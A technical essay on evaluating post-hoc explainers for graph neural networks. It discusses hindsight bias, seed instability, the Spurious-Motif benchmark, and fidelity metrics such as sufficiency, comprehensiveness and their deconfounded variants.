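A lower loss can also accompany a worse explanation when labels are not involved. Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a task in which they knew what information the model had to use. Each graph has a central node with 6 to 12 coloured edges, and the model must predict whether there are more edges of one colour than of another, such as more black than blue. Their model got every example right, which required counting all the edges of both colours. A faithful explanation should therefore keep all of those edges and drop everything else.

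Suppose a model predicts whether a graph has more black edges than blue ones. If the graph has four black edges and two blue ones, a single black edge gives the same answer. If black edges are not in the majority, an empty graph gives the same answer. An explainer that looks for the smallest subgraph with the right output will find these subgraphs, a problem that Schlichtkrull and colleagues call hindsight bias.

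| Method, all applied to the same fixed model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search for the smallest sufficient subgraph | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask, fitted to each graph separately | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask, with one network shared across graphs | 98.8% | 100.0% |

Recall is the share of the edges in use that a method finds. The exhaustive search solved its problem perfectly but still missed five sixths of the edges in use, so it was given the wrong problem to solve. The shared version of GraphMask does better because it judges each edge from the information available at that layer, without seeing the final answer, so it can't pick out the one edge that would suffice. The model was frozen in all four rows, so freezing it wasn't the obstacle here.

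The bias also appears in a working system, a three-layer network that answers questions from several documents. Removing the bottom layer's messages lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer, but GNNExplainer gave the bottom layer only 4.3% of the total importance. The shared version of GraphMask placed about half of its retained edges there. Sharing a network does not solve every problem, though, since both methods that deteriorated on Mutag also share one.

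The remaining failure concerns the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and other chance events in training. Miao and colleagues trained ten models with different seeds and explained each one. They compared their results with scores that Luo and colleagues had reported for a single selected model. The scores are AUCs for agreement with the ground truth, where 50 is random ranking, and the ± figures are standard deviations.

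| | BA-2Motifs, ten models | BA-2Motifs, one selected model | Mutag, ten models | Mutag, one selected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 67.35 ± 3.29 | 74.2 | 61.98 ± 5.45 | 72.7 |
| PGExplainer | 84.59 ± 9.09 | 92.6 | 60.91 ± 17.10 | 87.3 |
| GraphMask | 92.54 ± 8.07 | not reported | 62.23 ± 9.01 | not reported |
| Accuracy of the models explained | about 100% | 100% | about 90% | 87% |

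The most striking result is PGExplainer's on Mutag, where a run one standard deviation below the average would score about 44, which is worse than random, and a run one standard deviation above would score 78. A user could not detect this difference from the models' accuracy.

The fall from 87.3 to 60.91 may have causes other than not choosing a convenient model, which is the explanation Miao and colleagues give. Luo and colleagues explained a three-layer network of a different design from the two-layer GIN that Miao and colleagues used. Longa and colleagues found GIN the hardest of eight network types to explain on three of their four graph-classification datasets. Miao and colleagues also scored the post-hoc methods at the last epoch, when any overfitting has had the longest time to develop, but scored the self-explaining models (which select part of the input and predict from it) at the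 epoch with the best validation accuracy. However, they gave GNNExplainer an advantage by tuning its settings against the true explanations, which a real user wouldn't have.

The spread across runs is also hard to attribute, because each run changed both the model's seed and the explainer's. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues ran GraphMask five times on one fixed question-answering model, agreement between the runs was 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. So some of the spread on Mutag probably comes from the explainers.

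Self-explaining models can be unstable as well. DIR, for example, scored 64.44 ± 28.81 on Mutag in experiments by Miao and colleagues. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe another kind of instability in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*. When a self-explaining network receives its own explanation as input, it may select a different one, because removing or weakening edges changes the messages that reach the rest of the graph. This affects GSAT, among other methods.

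### The true label or the model's prediction?

Miao and colleagues define the second stage using the true label Y, so the explainer searches for a subgraph from which the frozen model can predict Y. The three explainers, as originally published, have a different objective.

- GNNExplainer can use either target. In a footnote, Ying and colleagues specify the predicted label for the question of why the model predicts a certain class. They reserve the true label for the question of how to make the model predict a desired class.
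- PGExplainer uses the model's prediction. Luo and colleagues list the label among the inputs to their algorithm for classifying graphs, but the loss compares the model's output on the subgraph with its output on the whole graph.
- GraphMask uses the model's prediction too. Schlichtkrull and colleagues penalise the distance between the model's original output and its output after masking.

If the model is always right, as on BA-2Motifs, the predicted and true classes are the same, so it makes little difference which one the explainer targets. On Mutag, about one prediction in ten is wrong. The toy model makes such a mistake on the scan with C = 1 and S = 0, where it outputs 0. Suppose the explainer may keep one feature or none, and fills in absent features from the whole population, so that the average output without S is 0.5. If its target is the prediction, 0, it keeps S, which reproduces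 the output exactly. If its target is the true label, 1, keeping S is the worst choice available, and the explainer does better by leaving S out, even though S caused the mistake.

An explainer fitted to true labels is unsuitable for investigating the model's errors. The two-stage formula doesn't describe what all post-hoc methods try to do, but it does suit a user who wants to predict the label from as little of the graph as possible.

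Whatever its target, an explainer can lower its loss only through the frozen model's response to the masked graph. The edges that PGExplainer settled on late in training on Mutag must therefore have pushed the model's output toward that target, at least when the rest of the molecule was masked. The model may also rely on those edges in whole molecules, in which case the later explanations were more faithful than the early ones and the falling AUC revealed a flaw in the model. Or it may react to them only in fragments unlike anything in its training data, in which case the explanations were misleading. Because agreement with the ground truth is low in both cases, it can't distinguish between them, but changing those edges in otherwise complete molecules and observing the output would help.

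### When the model is the object of study

Miao and colleagues want to help scientists discover which patterns in the data determine a property, such as the chemical groups that make a molecule soluble. Their criticism is sound for that goal, because a chemist needs both the model and the explanation to be right.

An auditor, by contrast, has to study the deployed model as it is, because retraining it to get a clearer explanation would produce a different model. One reason Ying and colleagues give for explaining a model is to find and correct its systematic mistakes before deployment. In the A-and-B example, the auditor needs to know that the model requires both features, because a fault that sets B to 0 would make every output 0. An explanation that named only A, because A is enough to determine the label, would hide the model's dependence on B.

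For the auditor, a low AUC isn't clear evidence against the explainer. Longa and colleagues call an accurate network "lazy" when it learns the pattern for one class and infers the other class from that pattern's absence. A network could classify BA-2Motifs perfectly by detecting houses and predicting "ring" whenever it detects none. A faithful explanation of a "ring" prediction would then not need to highlight the ring, and the benchmark would mark it wrong for leaving the ring out.

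Their experiments suggest that this happens. In one dataset, graphs in one class contain a grid or a house, and graphs in the other contain both. For the class with both shapes, explanations that agreed with the ground truth tended to have high fidelity scores. For the other class, the relation was reversed. Explanations that highlighted the expected grid or house preserved the model's output poorly, and those that preserved it also included parts of the random base.

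The ground truth for Mutag raises a similar doubt. Luo and colleagues note that carbon rings carrying NO₂ or NH₂ groups are known to cause mutations. They leave the rings out of the true explanation because rings also occur in harmless molecules, and they criticize GNNExplainer for highlighting a ring along with part of an NO₂ group. But a model might well rely on the combination of ring and group, and a faithful explanation would then include the ring.

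If ten equally accurate models trained from different seeds rely on different features, a faithful explainer should give ten different explanations. Recent work suggests that this Rashomon effect is common. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on tabular and image data, varying only the starting parameters, the order of the training data, or the random dropping of units during training. They compared explanations only between similarly accurate models that gave the same answer for the same input, and found that these models may still rely on different features. On the tabular data, changing the starting parameters generally produced the least agreement. They used four attribution methods, including simple gradients and occlusion, which are not trained and so have no seed of their own.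 The differences must come from the models, although a method that is sensitive to trivial differences between models could exaggerate them.

Graph networks show the effect too. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained 116 graph networks on real driving scenes to predict what a car will do next from a graph of the surrounding traffic. They compared feature importance across the 32 networks that came within 5% of the best one's performance, and across 100 tree-based models whose performance differed by no more than 2%. They report "significant explanation disagreement" and suggest that the ambiguity is inherent in the problem. With a gap of up to 5%, some of the networks may be slightly worse because they rely on worse features. But Spieker and colleagues also cite earlier work by Müller and colleagues, who trained models to give identical outputs on a dataset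 and still found that the models' explanations disagreed.

The auditor's reply does not excuse every failure. Hindsight bias harms her as much as it harms the chemist, because it gives a false picture of what the model uses. An explainer whose answer changes with its own seed while the model stays the same is just as harmful. Variation is harmless to her only if it comes from real differences between models, and only while the model she audited stays in service. When the developers retrain it, even on the same data and with no loss of accuracy, the new version may rely on something else, so she has to repeat the audit. No explanation of the old model could have shown whether this would happen, because that depends on models the explainer never had access to.

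## How can an explainer find the true cause in a model that predicts badly?

A faithful explainer cannot identify a cause that the model doesn't use. On the Spurious-Motif benchmark, however, post-hoc explainers identify the true cause clearly better than chance in models that predict the label only slightly better than guessing. The models may use the true cause more than their accuracy suggests, or the explainers may score well for reasons mostly unrelated to the models.

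### The benchmark

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, built Spurious-Motif from 18,000 synthetic graphs. Each graph joins a small shape, called the motif, to another shape, called the base. The motif is a cycle, a house or a crane, numbered C = 0, 1 or 2, and it alone determines the label. The base is a tree, a ladder or a wheel, numbered S = 0, 1 or 2. In the training data the three motifs are equally common, and the base depends on the motif:

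P(S) = b if S = C, and (1 − b)/2 for each of the other two bases

With b = 0.9, about 900 of every 1,000 houses in the training data are attached to a ladder, 50 to a tree and 50 to a wheel. A model that predicted the motif from the base alone, with "house" for every ladder, would be right on 90% of the training data. The test data pairs motifs and bases at random (b = 1/3), so the same model would be right a third of the time, no better than guessing.

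Miao and colleagues trained ordinary GIN networks, the type they also used on BA-2Motifs and Mutag, and applied three post-hoc explainers to them. The second column below gives the networks' accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. The columns to its right give the explainers' AUCs for agreement with the motif, where chance is 50.

| Training data | Accuracy of the GIN model (%) | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | GraphMask |
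|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 39.87 ± 1.30 | 62.62 ± 1.35 | 69.54 ± 5.64 | 72.06 ± 5.58 |
| b = 0.7 | 39.04 ± 1.62 | 62.25 ± 3.61 | 72.33 ± 9.18 | 73.06 ± 4.91 |
| b = 0.9 | 38.57 ± 2.31 | 58.86 ± 1.93 | 72.34 ± 2.91 | 66.68 ± 6.96 |

PGExplainer's average rose slightly as the spurious correlation grew stronger, but the rise is well within the spread between runs. The other two explainers did worst at b = 0.9 but stayed above 50.

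The shortcut accounts for only part of the low accuracy. Wu and colleagues also put graphs with larger bases in the test set to widen the gap between training and testing. Their ordinary network reached 33.61% at b = 0.9 and only 42.99% when trained on balanced data, where the base carried no information about the label, so most of the errors remained after the correlation was removed. The choice of network matters more. In experiments by Miao and colleagues, PNA, which combines the messages from a node's neighbours in several ways, reached 68.15%, 66.35% and 61.40% on the three datasets.

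*Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists GNNExplainer and PGExplainer with the AUCs that Miao and colleagues reported in 2022, but puts dashes in the accuracy column. The paper doesn't explain the dashes. They are probably there because a post-hoc explainer makes no predictions of its own, whereas a self-explaining model does and so has an accuracy to report. The dashes are defensible, but readers can't tell from the table that PGExplainer's AUC of 72.34 comes from explaining models that were wrong on about 61% of the test graphs. Printing the fixed model's accuracy, labelled as the model's, would fix this.

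Cai and colleagues also say that highlighted spurious structures "do not reflect the true decision logic of the model". The opposite is true for a model that relies on the base, where highlighting the base would be the faithful explanation.

### Where the scores could come from

One possibility is that the model has learned to recognise the motif but gives it too little weight. Consider a simplified version with two classes, where S and C are each +1 or −1 and the model's log odds for the class +1 are

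2S + C

The base always outweighs the motif, so the prediction follows S. When S and C are independent, the model is right half the time, the same as guessing. But changing C still changes the log odds by 2 in every graph, so an explanation that gives C some credit is faithful. For a graph with S = C = 1, the interventional Shapley values are 2 for the base and 1 for the motif. If each shape's credit is spread evenly over its edges, with 24 in the base and 6 in the motif, a base edge gets 0.083 and a motif edge gets 0.167. Every motif edge then ranks above every base edge, so this faithful explanation agrees perfectly with the ground truth, with an AUC of 100.

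An explainer that searches for a mask can also find the motif in this model. Removing the base leaves log odds of C, which gives the right answer for every graph, including those the model gets wrong. An explainer fitted to the true labels should therefore keep the motif. If the explainer is fitted to the model's predictions instead, the motif still has an advantage whenever S and C agree, because it is smaller. The usual logarithmic loss is then 0.31 for the motif alone and 0.13 for the base alone, so any penalty above about 0.01 per edge gives the motif the lower total. Reproducing the prediction requires the base only when S and C disagree.

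An explainer's built-in limits on the size or connectivity of an explanation could also raise its score without much help from the model. Miao and colleagues criticise such limits as potentially biased assumptions, but the limits suit Spurious-Motif, where the right answer is one small connected shape. Connectivity probably matters less than size. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) reports that keeping only the highest-weighted edges from GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, up to a fixed number, often left disconnected pieces that could not contain a motif.

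The AUC may also overstate how well the explainers do, because it compares all motif edges with all base edges. Suppose an explainer ranks five of the 24 base edges first, then the six motif edges, then the other 19 base edges. The AUC is 19/24, or 79%, yet none of the top five edges is in the motif. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), which searches for the parts of a neural network that carry out a given task, warns that AUC can be high while precision is low when the true explanation is a small share of the edges. Miao and colleagues also measured the share of GNNExplainer's top five edges that belonged to the motif, using the network design from Wu and colleagues. That share fell from 0.203 at b = 0.5 to 0.167 and then 0.066, a drop of two thirds. The AUCs in the table, which come from a different network, fell by less than 4 points.

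The AUC also does not distinguish explanations of right answers from explanations of errors. An explainer that ranked the motif perfectly when the model was right, and at random when it was wrong, would average about 0.386 × 100 + 0.614 × 50 = 69.3 per graph at b = 0.9. PGExplainer averaged 72.34. The comparison is rough, since the reported score may pool edges from different graphs, but it suggests that PGExplainer often ranked the motif highly when the model was wrong. In some of those cases, the motif may have counted against the answer the model gave.

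Finally, the explainers may be unfaithful. *WOMBAT* (2026) tests explainers on molecular models that are known to use a particular motif, so any departure from the motif is the explainer's error. For most motifs, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer largely failed to beat a random ranking. Methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, did much better, as did a sampling version of SHAP. The error in these tests was missing a motif that the model used, whereas the concern on Spurious-Motif is that explainers credit a motif that the model doesn't use. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that GNNExplainer or PGExplainer is faithful to a less transparent model.

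### Tests that would separate the readings

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The graphs are synthetic, so researchers could test the explanations by building new graphs and models.

| Test | Result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the motif in a whole graph and keep the base | The class probabilities change | The model uses the motif, even if the predicted class stays the same |
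| The same swap | The probabilities stay the same | Credit for the motif is unfaithful |
| Scramble the model's parameters and run the explainer again | The AUC stays near its old value | The score owes little to what the model learned |
| Score right and wrong predictions separately, and count motif edges among the top five | The AUC is high but the top five are mostly base edges | The score rewards the overall ranking and hides what a user would see |

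The most direct test would be to run PGExplainer on a model built to read only the base. A faithful explainer should rank base edges above motif edges, which would give an AUC below 50. If PGExplainer still scored about 72, we could learn nothing about the model from the explainer's success on Spurious-Motif.

Miao et al. and Cai et al. report accuracy and AUC but none of these tests, so we can't tell from their tables why the explainers find the motif.

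### True features inside shortcut models

Other data give good support to the idea that a model can encode the true cause but underweight it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks to tell landbirds from waterbirds in photographs where the background always matched the bird. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background (worst-group accuracy) was only 38.4%. When they showed birds on a grey background, without changing the network, worst-group accuracy rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. An explainer that masks out the background does much the same thing, so it could find the bird in a model that fails on the full picture.

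These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have learned something about birds before the experiment. Kirichenko and colleagues ran another test using networks without this earlier training, on images made of two halves. The top half showed an easily recognised digit that was spuriously correlated with the label, and the bottom half showed the harder true feature. When the correlation was perfect, worst-group accuracy was 0%. The researchers then fitted a new last layer, which turns the network's features into a prediction, on balanced data and kept the other layers frozen. This recovered the true feature with high accuracy when it was another digit or an item of clothing. It worked much worse when the true feature was the difference between a car and a truck, unless the training data included some images that broke the correlation.

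The weighting in the last layer also seems to explain much of what specialised training methods achieve. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that ordinary training and group DRO, a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group, gave similar results once the last layer was refitted. But the true and spurious features are not always separable. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) found that some units in the last layer respond to the true feature, some to the spurious one, and some to both. Coloured patches in images of skin lesions sometimes still influenced the network after the refit.

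For graphs, the closest evidence comes from GOOD-Motif, another benchmark with motifs and bases. In *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization*, Yao, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary GIN whose accuracy on shifted data rose from 35.4% to 73.0% during training. When they froze the network at epoch 10 and fitted a new last layer to balanced data, accuracy was already 87.5%, so the network had encoded the motif early but underweighted it.

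Refitting a model's last layer shows what the model encodes, but not whether it uses that information. Yao and colleagues also trained a network only to reconstruct graphs, without labels, and a new last layer reached 90.7% even though the network had never used the motif to predict anything. If a classifier's original last layer gives an encoded motif no weight, an explanation that credits the motif is still unfaithful to that classifier.

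A network doesn't always encode the true cause, either. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax*, ran the refitting test on Spurious-Motif itself. A network trained without labels, to make its summary of a graph share information with every node, stayed below 40% after the refit and did significantly worse than ordinary training with labels. They argue that the summary mostly describes the base because the base usually makes up more of the graph than the motif.

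According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the true feature well when that feature predicts the label with much less noise than the spurious one. Spurious-Motif seems to meet this condition, since the motif determines the label exactly and the base mismatches in 10% to 50% of training graphs. But the 42.99% that Wu and colleagues got from balanced data suggests that some networks recognise the motif poorly in the test graphs even without a shortcut. The GIN models in the table plausibly used the motif weakly, but how weakly, and whether enough to produce AUCs of around 70, is unknown.

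### Explainers built to resist confounding

Other researchers have designed post-hoc explainers to withstand spurious correlations while leaving the model frozen. In their work, "robust" usually means that the explanation keeps matching the model when the data change. This is a form of faithfulness, and it doesn't require the explanation to name the true cause of the label.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *OrphicX*, train a network that compresses a graph into a set of hidden numbers, some of which they reserve as "causal". Training maximises the influence of these numbers on the fixed model's prediction, and the explainer builds its mask from them. Node attributes, such as the type of each atom, can distort the estimate because they relate to the hidden numbers and also affect the prediction directly. OrphicX corrects for this with a standard formula from causal inference:

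P(y | do(Z)) = Σ P(y | Z, X) P(X), summed over X

Here y is the model's prediction, Z is the set of causal numbers and X is the node attributes. The formula draws X from the whole dataset instead of from graphs with similar Z. Interventional Shapley values treat absent features the same way.

To test robustness, Lin and colleagues split each dataset into two clusters by node attributes, trained the explainer on the larger cluster and tested it on the smaller. Mutag's clusters had 3,671 and 665 molecules. The team also used NCI1, a set of 4,110 compounds screened for activity against cancer cells. Each score is the percentage of graphs for which the fixed model makes the same prediction from the explanation as from the whole graph.

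| Share of edges kept | Mutag, original split | Mutag, shifted | NCI1, original split | NCI1, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77.2 | 67.1 | 77.1 | 71.6 |
| 80% | 78.8 | 71.5 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| 90% | 83.2 | 81.5 | 85.4 | 87.3 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that OrphicX is robust to the shift. That conclusion is generous for the smallest explanations on Mutag, which lost 10 points, and they tested no other explainer on the shifted data. They measured stability under shift, so if the fixed model relied on a shortcut, OrphicX would score well by finding it.

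Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of earlier explainers in *CIDER*. They distinguish the part of a graph that causes the model's output from the part that causes the label, and they train CIDER against the true labels to find the second. They then tested how well each method's subgraphs predicted those labels. On Mutag, CIDER scored between 64.0% and 67.4% depending on the size of the explanation, and OrphicX between 44.2% and 58.2%. On NCI1, OrphicX stayed close to 50%, the score expected from guessing between two equally common classes. The comparison gives CIDER an advantage, because the other explainers were designed to match a model's output. It also doesn't show that CIDER finds true causes, because a shortcut also predicts the label when the test data contain the same correlation. Spurious-Motif is a better test in this respect, because it breaks the correlation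 and marks the true motif.

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, start from a case like the lesion and the stamp, but with a perfect correlation: the label depends on x1, the model reads x2, and the explanation names x1. Their method, ROPE, looks for the simple model E that best imitates the fixed model B under the worst small change δ to the inputs:

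minimise over E: the average of max over δ of loss(E(x + δ), B(x + δ))

Each shift δ can change only a few features, by a limited amount. Changing x1 alone doesn't affect the output of the model B, but it can flip the output of an explanation based on x1, so ROPE rejects that explanation. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that if the average worst-case error is at most ε, then a small change to any one feature changes the outputs of the explanation E and the model B by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average.

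ROPE was tested on records of defendants released on bail, school pupils and hospital patients. Each explanation was built on data from one state, school district or county and tested on data from another. In the bail data, the best version of ROPE agreed with the fixed model on 82% of cases in the first state and 77% in the second. Agreement fell from 79% to 64% for LIME and from 76% to 66% for SHAP. Across all three datasets, the relative drop in agreement was 0% to 7% for ROPE and 12% to 23% for LIME, SHAP and MUSE, a method that summarises a model as a set of rules.

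Agreement alone can mislead, so the researchers also explained a logistic regression whose coefficients they knew, using bail data from the other state. The distance between the explanation's coefficients and the model's was 2.69 for ROPE, 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME. This is good evidence that ROPE identifies what the model relies on, even under shift, but not that it finds what causes the label.

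The two kinds of robustness conflict when a model relies on a shortcut. If a model uses only the base in Spurious-Motif, an explainer built for stability should highlight the base, because an explanation based on the motif would stop matching the model in the test data. The benchmark would then score the stable explainer below random guessing.

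## How is faithfulness to the model measured?

A test of faithfulness has to involve the model, unlike Spurious-Motif, which scores an explanation against the true cause of the label. Most tests produce a fidelity score by changing the input, using the explanation to predict how the output should change, and comparing that prediction with what the model does.

### Keeping and removing features

Suppose an explanation R names a few features of an input x, and let s(x) be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts for x. Two of the most common scores, which Shanklin and colleagues take from work on text by DeYoung and colleagues, are:

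sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

If R contains what the model relies on, the output should hardly change when only R remains, so a low sufficiency score is good. The output should fall sharply when R is removed, so a high comprehensiveness score is good.

Consider a version of the toy model that reads both the lesion C and the stamp S but gives the stamp more weight. Its log odds for class 1 are

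3S + C − 2

For a scan with S = C = 1, the log odds are 2, which correspond to a probability of 0.881. Removing a feature here means setting it to 0. Removing S lowers the log odds to −1 and the probability to 0.269, while removing C lowers them to 1 and 0.731.

| Explanation | Output with only this feature | Output without this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
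|---|---|---|---|---|
| "S" | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.150 | 0.612 |
| "C" | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.612 | 0.150 |

"S" does better on both scores, although C alone determines the label. This is the right result for a test of faithfulness, because the model responds more to the stamp. With two features, keeping one is the same as removing the other, so the two scores contain the same information here. With more features, they can disagree.

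If the explanation ranks the features, a deletion curve plots the model's output as they are removed one at a time in that order. Removing S first takes the output from 0.881 to 0.269 and then 0.119, while removing C first takes it to 0.731 and then 0.119. A better ranking makes the curve fall sooner. A common summary, called AOPC, averages the drop from the original output over the steps, which gives 0.687 with S first and 0.456 with C first. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds the features back.

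Papers on graphs use the same two scores under other names. For a graph G and an explanatory subgraph G′, the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines:

Fidelity+ = average of [s(G) − s(G without G′)]

Fidelity− = average of [s(G) − s(G′)]

Fidelity+ is comprehensiveness and Fidelity− is sufficiency, averaged over many graphs. Another version is less sensitive because it counts how often the predicted class changes instead of measuring the change in probability. In both versions, an explanation that is the whole graph gets a perfect Fidelity−, so only explanations of similar size can be compared fairly.

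The scores also depend on what replaces a removed feature. Take a scan with C = 1 and S = 0. Because the stamp is missing, the log odds are −1 and the model wrongly predicts class 0 with probability 0.731. Removing S by setting it to 0 changes nothing, so the explanation "S" gets a comprehensiveness of 0. If removal means setting S to 1 instead, the probability of class 0 falls to 0.119 and the same explanation gets 0.612.

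### How far the scores agree

Suppose a model's output is 0.5 if A or B is present, plus 0.4 if D and E are both present. With all four present, the output is 0.9. Keeping only A gives 0.5 and keeping only D gives 0, so the explanation "A" scores better than "D" on sufficiency. Removing A changes nothing, because B is still there, while removing D lowers the output to 0.5, so "D" scores better on comprehensiveness.

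Neither score has made a mistake. A is enough to produce part of the output, and D is necessary for another part. Shanklin and colleagues argue that most disagreement between fidelity scores is of this kind. A list of features could mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and the list itself doesn't settle which. They rewrite eight established scores in a common form and sort them by the claim that each one tests:

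- that removing the named features changes the output (comprehensiveness, AOPC);
- that the named features support the output by themselves, or that disturbing the others has little effect (sufficiency, insertion curves);
- that the numbers in an attribution predict the size of each change in the output.

A score of the last kind is infidelity, where lower is better:

infidelity = average of [φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

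Here φ is the attribution and I is a random change subtracted from the input. In the scan with S = C = 1, credits of 0.6 for S and 0.15 for C predict the effect of each removal almost exactly. Credits of 6 and 1.5 rank the features in the same order and so give the same deletion curve, but they predict changes ten times too large.

On this view, the choice of score should depend on how the explanation will be used. Shanklin and colleagues work through a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice. It replaces groups of the applicant's features with those of an approved applicant, uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the groups, and reports the groups with the largest shares. Ranking notices this way is equivalent to ranking them by a fidelity score that is higher when swapping more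 of the named groups goes with a larger fall in the log odds of default. The approved applicant takes the place of the zeros in the toy example, and is a more sensible comparison than a blank application for someone who wants to know why they fell short.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites experiments by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness scores correlated weakly with one another, so the best method on one was often the worst on another. *XAI-Units* (2025) concludes that such scores usually give only a rough idea of how one explainer compares with others, because nobody has the true attributions to check them against.

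*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests SHAP on 116 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from inside a language model. It compares SHAP's attributions with the effects of changing each feature directly. In the linear version of the experiment, the attributions had a correlation of 0.256 with the features' importance but −0.054 with the direction of their effects, which is indistinguishable from zero. The weights of a simple linear probe had a correlation of 0.410 with direction. Changing a feature only at the last word gave higher importance scores than changing it at every word.

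### The problem of strange inputs

A more serious problem is that most fidelity scores don't separate two reasons the output may change when part of the input is removed. The model may have lost information it relied on, or the altered input may be unlike anything in its training data, as with a scan that has a grey square over the lesion or a molecule missing half its bonds.

Removing pixels can greatly lower a classifier's accuracy because the altered images are unlike those it was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested an image classifier that correctly classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held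 most of the information the task requires, so the first network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

In graphs, strange inputs can reverse the ranking of explanations. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, trained a network on 3,000 graphs in which a house, cycle or crane is attached to a tree. The network was 95.8% accurate. They took one graph that it correctly classified as "house" and gave it only the house part, and it assigned "house" a probability of 0.21. The probability was 0.70 for another subgraph that contained less of the relevant information, so a sufficiency score would rank the worse explanation higher.

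Explainers that search for a subgraph with the right output are vulnerable to the same fault, since they optimise the quantity that sufficiency measures. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, ran GNNExplainer twice on a network that had classified a film review as positive. The review said the film "isn't going to win any academy awards" but will "definitely win some hearts". One run highlighted "definitely win some hearts", while the other highlighted "win academy awards", which reverses the original meaning by leaving out the negation. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing the network's internal numbers for the subgraph and the full graph, as well as the two outputs. This test is stricter because matching the output is no longer enough if the network reaches it by a different route.

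### Replacing what was removed

Wu and colleagues, the team that built Spurious-Motif, treat the strangeness of the input as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate even if neither affects the other. Their causal diagram has four variables: the full graph G, the explanatory subgraph G′, the model's prediction Y, and the shift D between full graphs and subgraphs. The arrows are

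G → G′ → Y and G′ ← D → Y

A fidelity score should measure the direct effect of G′ on Y. But G′ and Y are also connected through the shift, D, which influences both which subgraph appears and how the model reacts to it. Researchers can't hold D constant because they can't measure it.

The remedy is a standard technique called front-door adjustment, which needs a variable that lies between the cause and the effect. Wu and colleagues use G*, a realistic full graph built around the subgraph. The score for a subgraph g then becomes

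P(Y | do(G′ = g)) = Σ P(g* | g) Σ P(Y | g*, h) P(h)

The outer sum runs over completed graphs g* and the inner sum over subgraphs h. The researchers trained a generator on real graphs to produce the completed graphs, along with a second network trained to distinguish the generator's output from real data. For one film review, the explanation kept words and links including "weak" and "n't funny". Their ordinary score was 0.385, and their score averaged over 50 completions was 0.913.

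They then ranked six explainers by the ordinary score and by the new one, and compared each ranking with a reference. For the synthetic graphs, the reference was agreement with the true shape. For the graphs made from handwritten digits, it was agreement with the digit, and for the film reviews, it was the choices of 70 volunteers.

| Data | Rank correlation with the reference, ordinary score | Rank correlation with the reference, new score |
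|---|---|---|
| Shapes attached to trees | 0.011 | 0.943 |
| Handwritten digits | −0.142 | 0.943 |
| Film reviews | 0.657 | 0.714 |

The improvement is large, but the references measure plausibility and agreement with ground truth. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth may not exactly match how the model decides. The network is accurate enough that it probably does use the shapes, but the volunteers' choices in the film reviews are not evidence of faithfulness.

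The remedy itself can also give a high score to a feature the model never uses. A fixed model's output depends only on the graph it receives, so P(Y | g*, h) is the same for every h and the inner sum has no effect. This leaves the model's average output over realistic completions of the subgraph, which is the value function behind observational Shapley values and has the same weakness. The original toy model uses only the stamp, S. If we keep C = 1 and fill in S realistically, S is 1 in 90% of the completions, so the average output is 0.9. The explanation "C" therefore scores nearly as high as "S", which scores 1, because the generator avoids strange inputs by reproducing the correlations in the data.

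### Removing less

Another remedy is to remove so little that the input stays similar to the model's training data. In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) replace the two graph scores with randomised versions. For Fidelity+, they delete each edge of the explanation with probability α₁. For Fidelity−, they keep the whole explanation and keep each remaining edge with probability α₂. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the ordinary scores. At the other extreme, α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, the graph never changes and every explanation scores 0. They use α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9, which deletes about a tenth of the edges eligible for deletion in each sample, and average over 50 random samples.

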